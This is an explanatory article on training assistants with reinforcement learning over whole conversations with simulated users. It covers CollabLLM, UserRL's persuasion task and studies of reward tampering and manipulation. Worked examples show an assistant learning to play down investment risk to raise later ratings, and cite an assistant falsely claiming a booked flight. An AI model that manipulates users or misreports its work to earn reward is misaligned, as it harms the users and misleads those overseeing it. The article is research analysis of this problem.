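# Reinforcement learning on whole conversations with simulated users, and the incentive to influence the user

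## How is an assistant trained on conversations with simulated users?

Conversational assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, which are programs that produce text one *token* (roughly a short word) at a time. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of existing text, then to copy examples of good replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, some source of feedback scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This stage usually scores one reply at a time. But people talk with assistants over many turns, leave things out, correct themselves and change their minds, and researchers increasingly train on whole conversations.

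Training an assistant on whole conversations at scale requires something to write the user's turns. A *user simulator* is a language model that does this. Simulated users are older than today's language models. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023), a book that covers search engines and similar systems, cites work from 2006 that used simulated users to train spoken dialogue systems. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning for multi-turn agents more recently moved from tasks with a checkable end result to settings where a language model plays the other party. Such a simulator can write about anything, and what it writes depends on what the assistant wrote before. An assistant rewarded for how the conversation goes can therefore earn that reward either by serving the user or by changing the user.

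### Reward, return and credit

A few terms from reinforcement learning are needed throughout. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, give the standard definitions. The *policy* is the rule that picks the next action; for an assistant, the policy is the language model itself. A *reward* is a number attached to what the policy did. An *episode* is the stretch of interaction over which rewards add up, here one conversation. The *return* from turn $t$ is the sum of the rewards from that turn onwards, with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

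$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose a user asks for help with a cover letter without giving any details. The assistant can write a generic letter immediately or ask which job the letter is for. Suppose also that each reply gets a score between 0 and 1 and the conversation lasts three replies.

| First reply | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Return with γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
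| Writes a generic letter | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.03 |
| Asks which job it is for | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.50 |

*Turn-by-turn training* credits each reply only with its own reward. Writing the letter earns 0.6 and asking the question earns 0.2, so the assistant learns to write the letter. *Whole-conversation training* also credits each reply with later rewards. Writing the letter then earns 1.03 and asking earns 1.50, so the assistant learns to ask. Turn-by-turn training is the special case in which $\gamma$ is 0. With these invented numbers, asking earns more once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.46.

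A developer can generate whole conversations without doing whole-conversation training. For example, they can let the simulator and the assistant talk for ten turns, then score each reply separately and credit it only with its own score. The simulator then supplies contexts to practise in, but the assistant gets no reward for how a reply affects the user afterwards.

### One pass through the loop

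*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) builds its training conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. A language model reads each WildChat conversation and summarises what the person wanted, such as a more concise version of a text. For each training conversation, the program puts one of these summaries, the hidden intent, into the simulator's prompt. Some versions also add a persona, such as an impatient user who expects fast, short answers. The assistant receives neither the intent nor the persona.

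The simulator writes the opening message, the assistant replies, and the two alternate. The conversation stops when the simulator outputs an end marker or after five exchanges (91% of WildChat conversations are no longer than this). Two other language models then read the transcript and the hidden intent, and each gives a score from 0 to 10. The average of the two scores is the reward for the entire conversation. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses this reward to update the assistant, which then has the next batch of conversations with the same simulator.

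Suh and colleagues describe the user as the "transition function", the part of the environment that determines what situation the assistant faces next. In training on single replies, as Yang and colleagues point out, the next situation is just the text so far plus the token the model has just chosen, so nothing outside the model reacts. When training includes a user, the assistant's actions also change the *user state*, meaning what the user believes, feels, wants and has done at that point in the conversation.

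Simulators come in two main kinds. A *role-playing simulator* is a general assistant model instructed to act as a user. A *learned simulator* is a model trained to imitate real users, using what they wrote. Role-playing simulators are more common and tend to be more cooperative than people. Suh and colleagues found that the choice of simulator affects how well the finished assistant performs with real users.

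Several algorithms can carry out the update. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses a second model to predict the reward, raises the probability of actions that earn more than predicted, and limits how far the policy can move in one step. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a second model. It runs several conversations from the same starting point and weights each by how many standard deviations its score is above or below the group's mean. If four conversations score 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.2, so the best gets a weight of about +1.3 and the worst about −1.3. In the simplest multi-turn version, that weight applies to every token the assistant wrote in the conversation, so an early reply shares the credit for a late success. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a label of good or bad on each example, without a matched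 alternative, so it suits thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback.

### Three places the reward can come from

The score at the end of the loop has to come from somewhere, and the choice decides which changes in the user can pay.

One option is an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores the conversation without taking part in it, as in the Berkeley loop above. The judge can be given information that the assistant lacks, such as the hidden intent or a reference answer. Nothing the assistant writes changes the intent, so the judge can measure the outcome against it. But the judge also reads the user's messages, and may treat grateful ones as evidence of good service.

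The reward can also come from the simulator itself. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compares this option with an external judge model that assesses the assistant's latest reply in light of the conversation so far. The simulator produces the reward either as an extra output alongside the user's message or as part of an internal state that it generates as it plays the user. This reward depends directly on the simulated user's state, so whatever makes the user more content raises it, whether or not the help was good.

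Finally, the reward can depend on a checkable task outcome, such as whether the code passes its tests, the final answer matches the known one, or the right flight is booked. Flattering the user does not make code pass its tests. But a developer can also define success as a change in what the user thinks, and that reward would encourage the assistant to influence the user.

Many systems mix these sources. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments for language-model agents, orders existing methods by the complexity of the simulated user, from cooperative customers with a task to vague, emotional and persona-driven characters. Rewards also become more complex along this range, from a single signal of task success to separate reward models for qualities such as empathy.

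### CollabLLM: estimating what a reply does to later turns

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant on whole conversations. They argued that assistants trained on single replies respond passively to vague requests, guessing what the user meant and leaving the user to correct the result over several turns. They therefore rewarded each reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation, which they estimated by simulation.

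For a candidate reply $m_j$ at turn $j$, with conversation history $h_j$ and user goal $g$, the "multiturn-aware reward" is the expected score of the whole conversation that would follow:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j \mid h_j, g) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future}}\left[R^*(h_j, m_j, \text{future} \mid g)\right]$$

The program keeps the conversation history fixed, adds a candidate reply, and has the simulator and the assistant continue for up to two more turns. It does this three times, scores each conversation, and averages the scores. It then repeats the process with a different candidate reply to the same message. The difference between the two averages estimates how choosing one reply over the other affects the conversation's score.

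The conversation score $R^*$ is a task score plus an LLM judge's rating, minus a length penalty. For writing, the task score is similarity to a goal document; for code, it is the share of tests passed; and for mathematics, it is correctness. The judge rates qualities such as engagement between 0 and 1. The length penalty is capped at 1, which it reaches at 2,000 tokens for code and mathematics.

GPT-4o-mini played the user. For the writing task, its prompt included the goal document and instructions to be realistically lazy, make vague demands early on, include occasional typos and wrong dates, state preferences, and send an end signal once the goal was met or seemed out of reach. It also included a note that a user who knows little about the task might not notice incorrect statements. This is true of real people, and it means that some of the assistant's errors don't lower the simulated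 user's opinion of it.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with PPO and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse replies. In one of their coding examples, the user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The ordinary model immediately writes one that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. The trained model first asks about the user's preferences. A judge that rated the single reply for helpfulness scored the immediate code higher, but the multiturn-aware reward was much higher for the question, because the simulated continuations ended in correct code.

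Across the three kinds of task, Wu and colleagues report 18.5% better task performance on average than the best untrained baseline and 46.3% higher "interactivity". The interactivity figure deserves some caution because an LLM judge measured it, and a judge's rating of engagement was also part of the training reward. The largest gain therefore came on the measure closest to what the training rewarded. On a separate set of questions about short stories, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it answered only 72% of the unambiguous ones directly, down from 90%.

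The assistant was then tested with real people, 201 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker wrote a blog post, a piece of fiction or a personal statement over at least eight exchanges with one of three assistants: the base model, the same model prompted to be proactive, or CollabLLM. User satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and participants spent 10.4% less time than with the base model. They rated 56.9% of the CollabLLM documents 9 or above out of 10, against 39.3% for the base model.

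This is evidence that training on simulated users can help real ones, though only on writing tasks. Only the participants rated the quality of the documents, so a higher rating could reflect a better text or a more pleasant conversation. The time saved does not depend on anyone's opinion. One user of the base model complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", while a user of CollabLLM praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of". The second comment describes a welcome change in the user state. The training favoured such replies because the later turns scored better, and it would also favour replies that caused an unwelcome change if they had the same effect on the scores.

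### UserRL: eight tasks, one of them persuasion

The tasks can vary widely. In *UserRL*, a project of Salesforce and the University of Illinois, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) built eight environments, or "gyms", that share a common interface. In most of them, a rule or a known answer determines the reward.

| Environment | What the assistant has to do | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|
| TravelGym | Learn a traveller's preferences and choose bookings | 0.2 for drawing out a preference, 0.8 for an acceptable option, 1.0 for the best |
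| IntentionGym | Clarify a vague request | 0.4 to 1.0 for a missing detail, by importance |
| TurtleGym | Uncover the hidden twist in a story | Each improvement on its best explanation so far |
| TelepathyGym | Guess what the user is thinking of | 1 for the right guess |
| FunctionGym | Work out a hidden arithmetic rule | 1 for the right result |
| TauGym | Handle shop and airline requests with software tools | Completion of the task |
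| SearchGym | Answer general questions with web search | 1 for the right answer |
| PersuadeGym | Argue the user out of an opinion | Movement from "Strongly Agree" towards "Strongly Disagree" |

PersuadeGym differs from the other setups in that changing the user's mind is the task rather than a side effect. The simulated user starts in strong agreement with a controversial statement. After each argument, the same language model writes the user's reply and reports the user's new stance on a seven-step scale. The reward is the number of steps moved towards disagreement, divided by six. The simulator is instructed to be critical and to point out fallacies, but accuracy affects the reward only if the simulator catches an error and keeps its stance. The smaller of the two models that Qian and colleagues trained scored 0.40 before training and between 0.45 and 0.58 after it, depending on how they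 assigned credit.

Their comparison of credit schemes also explains much of the appeal of whole-conversation training. When each reply kept only its own reward, learning soon collapsed, because many useful replies get no reward at the time. In TelepathyGym, for example, a good question scores zero even though it narrows down the answer. The best scheme gave all replies in a conversation equal credit and multiplied rewards by 0.8 for each later turn, so a success on the fifth reply counted for about 41% of the same success on the first. With this scheme, the larger model averaged 0.57 over the eight environments, compared with 0.51 when rewards were added up without a discount. The models had first been trained to imitate about 1,000 successful conversations by GPT-4o, and without that start they stopped improving early.

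Qian and colleagues also ran the two guessing games with people in place of the simulated user, and scores rose. In TelepathyGym, the larger model scored 0.78 with people, up from 0.56 with the simulator. The people were five doctoral students in computer science, and some of them gave hints where the simulator would have answered only yes, no or maybe. The researchers call the test preliminary, and it provides little evidence about users who don't want to help the assistant.

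### Why developers simulate, and what laboratories have said

The most obvious reason to simulate users is that it saves money and time. Qian and colleagues estimate that one training run requires about 4 million requests to the simulator. The run goes through 2,000 tasks 15 times, with 8 conversations per task each time, for a total of 240,000 conversations of up to 16 turns. Human participants in the CollabLLM study received $10 for a conversation that averaged 28.4 minutes. At that rate, 240,000 conversations with people would cost $2.4 million and take about 114,000 hours. The simulated run took a day and a half on eight GPUs.

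Simulation also lets developers repeat an experiment exactly and produce data where real conversations are scarce or sensitive, according to *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (2025). Suh and colleagues add that it is safer, because an unfinished model may behave badly and a simulated user can't be harmed. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* likewise says the purpose of simulation is to improve an assistant before real users use it.

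Industry labs give similar reasons. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta Superintelligence Labs, write in *MIMESIS* that human conversations are costly to collect, hard to reproduce and hard to scale, and that simulated users have become common in benchmarks and, increasingly, in the later stages of training agents. They froze their own simulator and used reinforcement learning to train an agent against it. Microsoft researchers also took part in CollabLLM, and Salesforce researchers in UserRL.

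Research papers of this kind do not show that companies train their products in the same way. Moonshot AI's account of Kimi K2, a model the Chinese developer released in 2025, comes closer to showing this. Moonshot used simulated users and simulated tools to generate multi-turn conversations. An LLM judge checked each conversation against a rubric for its task, and the good ones became training data. A reply that improves the rest of a conversation is therefore more likely to be selected for training, even before any reinforcement learning.

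## When does rewarding a whole conversation make it pay to change the user?

In whole-conversation training, the user is part of the environment, so an early reply gets credit for later ratings from a user it may have changed. The *influence incentive* is the extra reward an assistant can expect from changing the user state rather than leaving it as it is. It can be positive, zero or negative, and a small invented example shows why.

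### A user who is wavering

A user is thinking of borrowing money to buy shares in a friend's company and asks an assistant for advice. The assistant can give balanced advice or play down the risk. The user rates each reply from 0 to 10. Balanced advice gets a 7 and leaves a 0.2 chance that the user buys the shares. Playing down the risk gets a 6, because the answer seems a little thin, but raises the chance to 0.8. The user later asks a follow-up question, which the assistant answers equally well in either case. If the user has bought the shares, they are excited and rate that answer 9. Otherwise, they rate it 6.

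| First reply | First rating | Chance of buying | Expected second rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced advice | 7 | 0.2 | 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.6 | 13.6 |
| Playing down the risk | 6 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 = 8.4 | 14.4 |

In turn-by-turn training, balanced advice scores 7 and playing down the risk scores 6, so the assistant learns to give balanced advice. When the whole conversation is rewarded, playing down the risk scores higher, 14.4 to 13.6, so the assistant learns to do that instead. The follow-up answer is equally good in both cases, so the extra 1.8 points it gets after the assistant plays down the risk come entirely from the change in the user.

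A discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks the second rating, so the totals become $7 + 6.6\gamma$ and $6 + 8.4\gamma$. They are equal when $\gamma$ is about 0.56, and above that influence wins. The best credit scheme in the UserRL experiments used a factor of 0.8, which would give 12.28 for balanced advice and 12.72 for playing down the risk. More generally, influence pays when

$$\gamma \cdot \Delta p \cdot g > c$$

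Here $c$ is the rating the assistant gives up now (1 point), $g$ is how much higher the next rating is if the user acts (3 points), and $\Delta p$ is the increase in the chance that the user acts (0.6).

Without discounting, influencing the user increases the total reward only if it raises the chance by more than one third in absolute terms. Whether the assistant learns to do it therefore depends on how easily the simulated user is swayed. Suppose that with real people, playing down the risk would raise the chance only from 0.2 to 0.4. It would then score 13.2, less than the 13.6 for balanced advice. An assistant trained on the easily swayed simulator would still learn to play down the risk, and would then give real people worse advice and get worse ratings from them. If the simulated user is instead too hard to sway, the assistant learns to give balanced advice, but it would still have an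 incentive to play down the risk if the developer later continued training on real users' ratings.

If some users shift by 0.6 and the rest don't shift at all, playing down the risk to everybody increases the average reward only when more than about 56% of users are the kind who shift. But if the assistant can recognise these users from what they write, it can play down the risk to them alone, which increases the average reward however few of them there are.

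A longer conversation can make even a weak push worthwhile, because each additional rating from a user who is still excited adds to the gain from the same early reply. A reply that raised the chance of buying by only 0.1 would gain 0.3 points per later rating and would make up for its initial loss after four of them. A longer conversation can also reverse the incentive. Suppose users give a third rating after the shares have fallen, and those who bought give a 2 while the others give a 6. The totals are then 18.8 for balanced advice and 17.2 for playing down the risk. Whether training favours influence can therefore depend on whether the simulated conversation ends before users start to regret buying.

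### Gaming a rating and changing the rater

*Feedback gaming* means getting a high rating from a user by means that don't serve the user. Some of it works in a single turn, without changing the user. For example, a user who already has strong political opinions may reward agreement, and an assistant can learn to agree. Changing the user so that later ratings rise takes at least two turns, one to make the change and another to collect the reward.

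*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained assistants in both kinds of setting. Its political conversations last a single turn. Its advice setting has two turns, and the simulated user's own action affects the later ratings, an arrangement the researchers call unrealistic.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) makes a similar distinction between *reward gaming*, in which an agent exploits flaws in the process that computes its reward, and *reward tampering*, in which it modifies that process. The paper's example of tampering is a small grid on which an agent should collect diamonds and leave rocks alone. Some squares hold the settings that determine what a rock and a diamond are worth, and the agent can flip a setting by standing on its square. The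 agent scores highest by making both objects worth +1 and then collecting both.

*Feedback tampering* is a form of reward tampering. It can arise when a user's feedback continually updates the reward function, because the agent can then influence the user to give feedback that raises its reward without benefiting the user. The case of the wavering user is similar. The user's rating is itself the reward, so there is no separate reward function to update, but the assistant still gets a higher reward by changing the user who gives the rating.

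The line between gaming the reward and changing the user is less sharp than these examples suggest. People rate a reply after they have read it, and reading it may already have changed them. If an assistant falsely claims to have booked a flight, and the user believes it and gives a high rating, the assistant has changed a belief and been rewarded for it in the same turn. Turn-by-turn training can teach this false claim because the rating comes immediately, but it gives the assistant no credit for creating a belief that raises a rating only two replies later.

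With a simulator, a developer can measure the delayed part directly. They can run two conversations that differ only in the first reply, insert the same follow-up answer into both, and compare its ratings. A difference means the first reply changed how the simulated user rates. A real person can't have both conversations from the same starting point, so measuring this in people requires randomly assigned groups.

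### Decision processes in which the reward function changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the problem a general form. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of the next state, and one fixed reward function. They then add a set $\Theta$ of *cognitive states*. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the transition function covers both the situation $s$ and the person:

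$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

This is a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. In a training conversation, $s$ is the transcript so far, the action $a$ is the assistant's reply, and $\theta$ is the part of the user state that affects evaluation. The simulator serves as $\mathcal{T}$. When the wavering user buys the shares, $\theta$ changes, and the same follow-up answer then earns 9 instead of 6.

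Once evaluations can change, "maximise the reward" is no longer a complete instruction, because somebody has to choose which evaluation counts. One option is *real-time reward*, which evaluates each step by the person's cognitive state at that step:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

$H$ is the horizon, the number of steps over which rewards add up. Ratings after every reply are of this kind. *Final reward* instead evaluates everything by the person's last cognitive state, and *initial reward* by the first. A single rating at the end of a conversation resembles final reward. A judge's score is closer to initial reward if it compares the outcome with what the user wanted at the start, at least if the user's later messages don't sway the judge.

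Final reward does the least to discourage influencing the user, because lower ratings earlier in the conversation don't count. If the wavering user gave only one rating, at the end, and it followed the same pattern of 9 and 6, playing down the risk would earn 8.4 on average, compared with 6.6 otherwise. Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary training on human preferences to final reward because annotators compare replies after reading them, so a reply can gain by first persuading them through flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding information.

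Their main example of real-time reward is a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob dislikes them at first, so his first exposure earns −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives each further exposure +100. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. With a horizon of three or more steps, the best policy under real-time reward is therefore to show him conspiracy theories at every step.

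The original Bob would want the system never to do this, even if he became a believer, while the converted Bob would want it always to do this. Carroll and colleagues call a process *normatively ambiguous* when, as here, no policy is best by both standards. The example already assumes complete knowledge of both sets of preferences, so more data about Bob would not settle this, and the developer has to decide which Bob's evaluation should count.

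To say that a system influenced Bob, we also need to know how he would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues assume an *inaction policy*, under which the system does nothing. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution over sequences of cognitive states than inaction does. There is an incentive to influence if every optimal policy has this effect. The definition is deliberately neutral about whether the influence is good.

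An inaction baseline is also hard to apply to an assistant that a user has just asked for advice. Suppose the wavering user would buy the shares with probability 0.5 if the assistant stayed silent. Balanced advice lowers that probability by 0.3 and playing down the risk raises it by 0.3, so both count as influence of the same size. If the baseline is balanced advice instead, only playing down the risk counts. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the inaction policy is difficult to specify in practice, and recommend more caution about influence where specifying it is especially difficult.

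### Longer horizons can create an incentive or remove one

Researchers have disagreed about whether shorter horizons are safer. Some recommended them as a way to avoid influence, others found that influence can increase reward even within a single step, and still others argued that a longer horizon can remove it. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, since an assistant can't learn a five-step plan from two-step episodes. It also leaves more time to make up the reward lost by influencing the user, as with Bob. But it can also expose delayed harms. In their example, a system with a one-step horizon always chooses clickbait, which gets a high immediate reward but erodes the user's trust in later recommendations. A system with a longer horizon avoids it. They note that YouTube explored longer horizons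 partly for this reason.

They also prove a theorem about when influence makes up for the reward lost in carrying it out. It covers a finite process with two possible reward functions, in which a particular action moves the person from one to the other and nothing moves them back. If the average real-time reward per step after the change is higher, by any fixed margin, than the best average without it, then influence becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough. This is because making the change loses a finite amount of reward, while the gain from it keeps accumulating and eventually exceeds that loss.

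The theorem applies to sufficiently long horizons, so it doesn't establish that influencing the user raises total reward in the training conversations described earlier, which last at most five exchanges in one project and 16 turns in another. It also makes the strong assumption that the change in the user is permanent, when a user who has calmed down or read something else may return to the earlier view. For an actual training run, the developer has to estimate how large the shift is, how much reward is lost in producing it and how long it lasts.

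The optimiser also has to find the strategy. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and say their multi-step method didn't optimise well enough. The result gives little reassurance about better methods, but it shows that a longer horizon doesn't automatically produce more harmful influence.

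### When the user's state lies on the path to reward

A developer may want to know whether a planned training setup rewards influence at all, before measuring any probabilities. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, offer a test based on a *causal influence diagram*. This is a graph with one kind of node for the agent's decision, another for facts about the world and a third for the quantities the agent maximises, with arrows for causal effects. An *instrumental control incentive* on a fact $X$ is possible exactly when the graph contains a path from the decision $D$ through $X$ to a utility $U$:

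$$D \rightarrow X \rightarrow U$$

Each arrow can stand for several steps. In the main example, a recommender chooses posts, the posts affect a user's opinions, and the opinions affect what the user clicks on. Since the recommender maximises clicks, the user's opinions lie on a path from its choice of posts to its objective. The recommender might, for instance, provoke strong emotions because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict.

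For the wavering user, $D$ is the first reply, $X$ is whether they buy the shares, and $U$ is the total of the ratings that count towards the first reply. The path through the purchase exists in whole-conversation training but not in turn-by-turn training, where $U$ excludes the second rating. Turn-by-turn training can still reward the false claim about a booked flight, because a path through the user's immediate belief remains.

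A path only makes the incentive possible. The full definition compares the expected utility of an optimal policy with what it would be if $X$ took the value that some other decision $d$ would have produced, while everything else stayed the same:

$$V(\pi^*, X_d) \neq V(\pi^*)$$

Here $V(\pi^*)$ is the expected utility of the optimal policy $\pi^*$, given what the agent knows when it decides, and $V(\pi^*, X_d)$ is the same quantity with the substituted value of $X$. The inequality must hold for every optimal policy. In the example, the optimal policy is to play down the risk, for a total of 14.4. If the reply and its rating of 6 stay the same, but the user's chance of buying is 0.2, as it would be after balanced advice, the total drops to 12.6. The difference of 1.8 comes through the purchase, so there is a control incentive.

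Such an incentive can exist even when playing down the risk does not pay off. With the less impressionable users, whose chance of buying rises only from 0.2 to 0.4, balanced advice is optimal at 13.6. Combining its rating of 7 with the higher chance of buying would give 14.2, so the inequality still holds. The user's decision affects the reward, but the available way of changing it lowers the rating too much. A stronger assistant might find a reply that makes the purchase just as likely and still gets a 7. Everitt and colleagues note that the graphs don't show the relative strength of incentives and that one has to know the causal relationships beforehand.

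The graphs can also help in designing a reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) uses them this way for parts of the state that designers don't want an agent to have an incentive to control.

### Influence across episodes and influence within one

Some systems have an incentive to change people even though their designers thought they had ruled it out. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that are supposed to take their inputs as given. The paper uses *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. For example, a program that predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better, by making users more predictable, or by driving away users who are hard to predict.

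Krueger and colleagues distinguish four things that people often call an incentive. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *hidden* if the learner behaves as though it were absent, and *revealed* if the learner would come to act on it with enough capacity and experience. It is *pursued* if the learner does act on it. An incentive can be present but hidden because the learning algorithm never connects an action with its later benefits. It can also be revealed but not pursued, perhaps because the behaviour is too hard to learn.

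They tested this with a simple prediction problem. The system has to predict two random numbers that both average zero, so zero is the most accurate prediction for each at any single step. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable at the next step, and therefore easier to predict. An ordinary learning algorithm did not learn to use this effect. They then added an outer loop, *population-based training*, which runs several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. With this loop, the learners often predicted one number less accurately to make the other easier to predict. The outer loop selects learners on results that include the effects of their earlier predictions, so it rewards giving up accuracy at one step to gain it later, which the inner algorithm does not.

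In a second test, an agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Defecting earned more reward immediately, while cooperating earned more later. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so an agent that considered only the present reward would always defect. Both population-based training and Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, sometimes produced cooperation anyway. A discount factor of 0 therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent ignores the future. In a simulated news recommender, population-based training produced earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests.

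In whole-conversation training, unlike in these cases, the influence happens within the conversation being rewarded. Krueger and colleagues worried mainly about effects that cross a boundary the designer meant the learner to respect, such as the end of a step or an episode. The wavering user changes between the first and second replies of one conversation, and the objective openly adds up both ratings, so the incentive to change the user doesn't require a hidden outer loop. Krueger and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning normally encourages an agent to bring about states with higher reward.

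If each conversation starts with a fresh prompt and the simulator doesn't change, the assistant's influence on a simulated user can't affect later conversations. Real users remember earlier conversations and come back, so a developer who repeatedly deploys an assistant, collects ratings and trains on them has to consider influence both within a conversation and across conversations.

Turn-by-turn training can also have an outer loop like the one that revealed the incentive in the prediction test. Suppose a developer trains several assistants turn by turn and keeps the one whose users are most satisfied at the end of a conversation. This selection rewards an assistant for the effect of its first reply on later ratings, even though no individual training update does.

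Krueger and colleagues propose a countermeasure called *context swapping*, which rotates learners through several copies of the environment so that none stays to benefit from its own influence. It worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender. For conversations, it would mean giving each assistant a different user at every turn. That would also remove the credit for asking a useful clarifying question, and providing that credit was a main reason for training on whole conversations.

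### Which influence is wrong?

The same arithmetic as for the wavering user can also reward good teaching. Suppose a student asks for help with a maths problem. If the tutor writes out the solution, the student rates the reply 7 and has a 0.2 chance of understanding the method. If the tutor makes the student try first, the student rates the reply 6 and the chance rises to 0.8. A student who understands the method rates the next reply 9, and one who doesn't rates it 6. The expected totals are again 13.6 for writing out the solution and 14.4 for making the student try first. Whole-conversation training therefore favours making the student try first, even though turn-by-turn training would favour writing out the solution.

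Consoling somebody has the same structure, since a person who feels better may rate the rest of the conversation more highly. A general penalty on changing the user would therefore remove much of what people want from an assistant. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that a different story about Bob with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable, so the mathematics alone may not identify the right objective. Krueger and colleagues likewise distinguish an assistant with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. An assistant with an incentive to preserve preferences would have a reason to keep good arguments and evidence away from its users.

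Separating acceptable influence from manipulation requires a further criterion. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) review definitions of manipulation proposed by researchers and philosophers and find that they draw on four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

*Incentive* is the easiest to examine, because the developer knows the reward and can draw the causal graph. But it doesn't distinguish the tutor from the assistant that plays down a risk. A program that chooses the order of maths exercises has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless without one. Manipulation also doesn't require a training incentive, since a language model can imitate manipulative text from its training data.

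*Intent* would distinguish a systematic strategy from an accident. The distinction matters in training by trial and error, because the assistant will occasionally produce a manipulative reply by chance. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they make no claim about what the system experiences. There is no agreed way to measure intent, but one proposal is to change the consequences of an action and see whether the system adapts. This is fairly easy with a simulator. A developer could make buying the shares lower the next rating, retrain the assistant, and see whether it stops playing down the risk. If it does, the earlier behaviour depended on the reward from changing the user.

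*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues consider it a likely requirement for manipulation. They call influence that a person knows about persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if they don't. The tutor's influence isn't covert if the student understands why the answer is missing. The assistant that plays down the risk is influencing the user covertly, because the user doesn't know what it left out.

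But awareness is a matter of degree, since a user may know that they are talking to an AI system without knowing that its training rewarded high ratings. Asking users afterwards whether they were influenced is unreliable, because people tend to agree when a researcher suggests that something influenced them. Checking the assistant's statements for falsehoods isn't enough either, because true statements can also influence people. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of discouraging somebody from boarding a plane by telling them about real recent crashes.

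*Harm* comes closest to what most people object to, but identifying it requires a comparison. One definition they discuss counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off, on balance, without it. This raises the baseline problem again and adds the question of what "better off" means. Harm and manipulation also don't always occur together. Making organ donation the default increases registrations partly because people don't bother to opt out, and some would call that a beneficial manipulation. Others would say that bypassing a person's deliberation is itself a harm.

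The developer can't answer this question from the ratings. The user who bought the shares rated the next reply 9, and the loss may come months after the last rating.

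## What do assistants learn when the simulated user's approval is the reward?

The example of the wavering user shows which strategy would score highest, but not whether a training algorithm would find it, especially if training starts with an assistant that already avoids harmful advice. Williams and colleagues released the founding experiment on this question in November 2024 and published it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They trained an assistant on simulated users' approval alone, in four kinds of conversation where a harmful reply can please the user more than a good one. Harmful behaviour increased in all four.

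### How ratings became training data

The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model from Anthropic, wrote about 130,000 opening situations, and no training run used the same one twice.

After each reply, a language model estimated how the user would rate it from 1 to 10. In three of the four kinds of conversation, this rater was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the fourth it was GPT-4o-mini, because the researchers found the smaller model too unrealistic there. The reward was the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the rater gave each one. If the rater put 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8, for example, the reward was 7.4. The reward could therefore differ between replies that would have received the same whole-number rating.

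To imitate thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, Williams and colleagues ranked the conversations by average rating and labelled the top sixteenth good and the bottom sixteenth bad. Out of 160 conversations, that gives ten good and ten bad, and the other 140 go unused. They used these labels to update the assistant with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), then had it hold a new batch of conversations. They repeated this cycle until ratings stopped rising. They evaluated the version with the highest ratings, since a developer would probably choose that one.

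A label applies to every reply in a conversation. In the smallest case of whole-conversation training, a conversation with two replies, the first reply therefore also gets credit for the second rating.

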